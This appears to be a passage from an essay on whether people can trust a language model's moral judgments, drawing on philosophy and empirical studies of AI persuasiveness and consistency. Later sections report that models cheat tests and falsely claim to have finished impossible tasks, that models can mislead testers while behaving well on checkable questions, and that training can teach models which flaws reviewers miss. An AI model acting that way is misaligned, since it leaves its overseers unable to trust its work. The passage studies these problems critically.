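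A human friend also learned much of her morality from other people. But the reader has some reason to think she extends it to new cases roughly as he does, because she feels and reasons in similar ways. He knows much less about how the model extends what it learned.

Training on human text also seems to leave many moral questions open. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites work by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, who found that models often disagreed with each other on everyday dilemmas, although each was internally consistent. If human writing settled the answers, models trained on much the same writing should have agreed more. According to Northeastern University's *What philosophical views do AIs take*, the philosopher David Freeborn gave various models the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which asks philosophers for their positions on major philosophical questions. The survey can show how much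 a model agrees with philosophers, but nobody has an answer key to check whether either is right.

### If moral truth depends on people

Some truths may depend on human responses. On one common view, a joke is funny if it tends to amuse people who understand it. Some philosophers think wrongness is similar, so that an act is wrong if well-informed and impartial people would disapprove of it. Philosophers call such properties response-dependent.

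If wrongness is response-dependent, a mind without human feelings can't tell what is wrong from its own reactions, but it may still learn from ours. A man with no sense of humour could become a good judge of jokes by watching audiences, and a language model has learned from the recorded reactions of a great many people. But if the man heard a new kind of joke, he would have to guess whether people would laugh, while anyone else could listen to it and notice whether they found it funny.

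Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, thinks in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that ethics may be partly like this. He asks whether people may use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no uniquely correct way to extend existing moral practices to that question, he says, but people may still care about extending them in their own way. Teaching an AI to do so would then be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics. He expects advanced AI systems will eventually be able to reason in ways humans would endorse on reflection, and he worries more about whether they will be disposed to do so. He also admits that different people might extend their values differently.

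The simplest theory of this kind treats a moral claim as a report of the speaker's own attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* illustrates it with Jane, who says that eating meat is wrong, and Eric, who says that it is permitted. On this theory both may be right, so they don't really disagree. Critics object that they obviously do. The theory would also mean that the model's reply couldn't correct the reader, since it would be about the model's attitudes, if it has any.

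Sharon Street defends a subtler theory, on which a person's reasons depend on what follows from her starting values and the facts. On this view, an "ideally coherent eccentric", such as a Caligula who wants above all to torture people and makes no mistake of fact or logic, has no reason to stop. This conclusion sounds monstrous. Street compares such characters to an alien species, and Vavova reports her suggestion that really understanding how different they would be might disrupt our intuitions about them.

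If Street is right, an AI with values quite foreign to the reader's could reach a conclusion about promises that follows perfectly from its own values but gives him no reason to accept it. He would want to know what follows from his values. Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI systems would find such questions easier, because one can verify what people would care about in given circumstances. That is true if someone can arrange the circumstances, but nobody has ever been fully informed and perfectly consistent, so we can't observe what such a person would care about.

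If moral truth is independent of what anyone feels or values, we can't assume that human faculties are better suited to discovering it than a machine's. Street uses evolution to argue against philosophers who believe in such truths. She says natural selection favoured values that helped our ancestors to reproduce, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if those values also matched truths that had nothing to do with reproduction. Darwin remarked that if people lived like hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

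A believer in independent moral truth can reply that evolution also gave humans a general ability to reason, which they have used to correct some of their inherited values. A language model's training rewarded prediction and approval, which need not lead to moral truth any more than reproduction does, but it may also have produced a general ability to reason. So the difference in its faculties counts neither for nor against it in advance. A model that learned its values from human writing may also have picked up any errors that evolution left in human values.

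Humans might still have an advantage because they can feel pain. Bentham's Bulldog raises the possibility that a mind unable to feel pain could not see that pain is bad. He replies that models will probably learn the intuition from human writing, and that people could build conscious AI systems for moral reflection if consciousness is necessary. But if a model's judgment that pain is bad comes only from human writing, it doesn't independently confirm what people wrote.

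### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

People take a friend's word about train times, but many find it odd to give up meat just because a friend says eating it is wrong, without understanding why. Philosophers have tried to explain this difference, and some deny that it is justified.

David Enoch defends moral deference by pointing to the people our actions affect. Suppose a woman would act wrongly in three out of ten hard cases if she followed her own judgment, but in only two if she followed her friend's. If she insists on thinking for herself, someone suffers an extra wrong for the sake of her independence. Alison Hills replies that a good person must understand why an act is wrong, as well as believe that it is. Someone who merely takes another's word has no such understanding to apply to the next case.

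Sarah McGrath argues that moral experts are hard to identify. People can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but they have no similarly independent way to check a moral adviser. Her point is a bigger problem for deference to AI than Hills's. A model that gives its reasons may help the reader understand, but the reader doesn't know how often the model is right, and Enoch's woman needed to know that her friend was right in eight cases out of ten.

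In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that Americans rated GPT-4o's moral advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of "The Ethicist", a column in the *New York Times*. Without an answer key, we can't tell from these ratings which advice was right, only which advice readers found more convincing.

The advice also changes people's minds. In a 2023 experiment by Sebastian Krügel and colleagues, 767 people read advice from ChatGPT and then judged whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. The chatbot had sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. People's judgments tended to follow whichever advice they read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, but 80 per cent said they would have judged the same way without the advice. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) warns that models that consistently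 favour one moral principle could gradually shift public attitudes, for instance about how to allocate healthcare. It suggests that the models may be persuasive because they seem impersonal, whereas people resist moral arguments when they suspect the speaker of trying to override their principles.

Even without an answer key, people can catch some errors by testing a model for consistency. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues described moral conflicts to language models from each party's point of view. In 48 per cent of the conflicts, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong. If one party was in the wrong in each of those conflicts, then one of the two answers was false, whichever party it was, so at least 24 per cent of all the answers were false.

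That year, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues also found that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so a model's advice could reverse when a question changed from whether to do something to whether to refrain from it. People showed no such tendency. Readers can run a similar test by asking a model, in separate conversations, whether promises to the dead bind anyone and whether people are free to break them. If the model answers no to both, they can disregard its opinion. Consistent answers don't show that the model is right, because it could be consistently mistaken.

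### From questions people can check to questions they can't

Bentham's Bulldog describes a more ambitious plan, which he credits to Carl Shulman. Developers would build several very capable AI systems that reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple general principles. The developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then trust the one that did best to answer the questions nobody can check.

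The plan assumes that methods of reasoning that work on checkable questions also work on uncheckable ones. As with the classifier and children's scans, a better record helps little if it probably doesn't carry over. A reader might think there is a 30 per cent chance that a model's skill carries over to ethics, and that otherwise its answers there are no better than coin flips. Even if the model had a perfect record on checkable yes-or-no questions, that reader should be only 65 per cent confident in its answers about ethics.

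Some evidence supports the assumption. Bentham's Bulldog argues that evolution never selected people for getting philosophy right, yet the general intelligence it produced lets them know some philosophical truths. A sceptic about philosophical knowledge will reject the example. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that success in science may come mostly from finding simple theories that fit the data, and that ethics may also require the right starting intuitions. A system with the wrong intuitions might reason consistently and still reach false conclusions. He thinks superintelligent systems would at least avoid some common human errors, such as neglecting the scale of a problem because it is hard to picture.

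In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith considers how people could judge AI work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. He distinguishes three kinds of research. The easiest to judge is research where success means improving a number, such as a model's score at predicting text. In "normal science", researchers rely on experiments, new predictions and mathematical proof. In "conceptual research", which includes philosophy and thinking about the distant future, they can only think and argue. He thinks humans have a fairly weak record of judging such work, though he adds that philosophers agree more about which work is good than about which answers are right.

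Carlsmith proposes studying how skill carries over to questions people can't check by running tests on questions they can. Developers could train a model on physics problems at the first level of difficulty and test it on the second. If it does well, that is some evidence of how it would do on the third, which they can't grade. They could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see whether an AI helps people find the ones they had missed. These are good experiments, but going from level two to level three in physics is a smaller step than going from physics to ethics. Carlsmith also warns that a system deliberately misleading its testers could behave well on the checkable questions and badly on the rest.

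Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, are more pessimistic. They point out that if nobody can judge performance on a task, nobody can directly measure whether a skill carries over to it. They also cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. People caught these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible. A model might respond similarly to an ethical question it couldn't answer, and nobody would know.

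Long-range forecasts are easier to test than ethics. Carlsmith suggests training a model only on data up to some past date and asking it to predict what happened next. A model trained only on text written up to 1990 could make 35-year forecasts that we could check today. The results would be a much better guide to the seaside town's case than the model's record at predicting one year ahead, since Philip Tetlock found that political experts' forecasts fell towards chance at about five years ahead. But the forecasts would not be independent tests, because a single surprise, such as the spread of the internet, would affect many of them at once.

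Someone could try the same with ethics by training a model only on texts from before 1750 and seeing whether it condemned slavery. It would be impressive if it did, but the test treats the modern view as the right answer. Many people in 1750 would have disputed the marking, as Beth would if Ann marked her answers about abortion.

Bentham's Bulldog describes another plan, in which philosophers judge a first generation of AI systems by the quality of their reasoning, those systems judge the next, and so on. It relies on the observation that people can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce. He admits that the process might never reach one answer, because a perfect Kantian and a perfect utilitarian might reason equally well. He would trust conclusions more if different systems converged on them, but such agreement is weak evidence if the systems learned from the same texts.

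These doubts apply to the reader as well. Being good at chess and tax forms doesn't show that he is good at ethics, and he can't check his moral intuitions any more than he can check the model's. The argument from self-trust doesn't apply to the model, so it gives him no reason to trust the model on ethical questions, where he can't get a track record either.

### Arguments instead of trust

Perhaps the reader doesn't need to trust the model. If he follows each step of its argument and accepts the conclusion for those reasons, he isn't deferring by Matheson's definition. This works best when a point is hard to find but easy to see once found. The shift in the meaning of "harm" may be such a point. He missed it twice, but he can compare the two sentences and judge for himself.

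Following the argument works less well when the model claims that an argument has no flaw, because the reader would have to look for every flaw himself. It also doesn't show him what the model left out. Every sentence in a case for breaking promises to the dead might be true, even if the case omits the best consideration against breaking them.

A persuasive argument can also be unsound. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. That inference is reasonable if Bob couldn't have invented such a detailed story, but a superintelligent Bob could have. Similarly, if a model could have argued just as convincingly for the opposite conclusion, the fact that a reader finds its argument convincing is only weak evidence that the conclusion is true.

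Training can make this worse, because it can teach a system which mistakes people miss. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 arguments, half of them sound. She accepts all the sound ones and misses the flaw in 5 of the others, so 9 per cent of the 55 arguments she accepts are bad. Now suppose training has rewarded a model for arguments she accepts, and half of its flawed arguments contain flaws of the kind she misses. If she reads 100 of its arguments, again half of them sound, she accepts 25 bad ones along with the 50 sound ones. A third of what she accepts is now bad, though she reads as carefully as before. Bowkis and colleagues call this "optimisation pressure".

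Experiments have shown the effect in cases where the right answers were known. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained a model on human approval and found that it became better at convincing people but no better at answering questions about a text. The share of its wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested political persuasion with nearly 77,000 people and 19 models. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their factual claims less accurate.

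One remedy is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides, so that each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about stories that the human judges hadn't read. The judges picked the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one. But the debaters could quote the story, and the program marked which quotations were genuine. A debate about promises to the dead would have no such text to settle it. Carlsmith also doubts that breaking a problem into small parts and holding debates would let a crowd of untrained people judge new work in string theory.

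How a system presents a question can also influence the answer. In his later essay, Carlsmith describes an AI that can predict how a person's answer will depend on the way it explains the matter. The AI may then have no neutral way to ask her. The reader can reduce this problem by writing down his own view before reading the model's, and by asking separately for the best case on each side.

Even then, an argument about ethics usually rests on some premise that he can judge only by whether it seems true to him, such as that nobody can wrong a person who can no longer be harmed. If he accepts the premise because it seems true, he is relying on his own intuition. If it doesn't seem true and he accepts it because a very capable model treats it as obvious, he is still deferring to the model.
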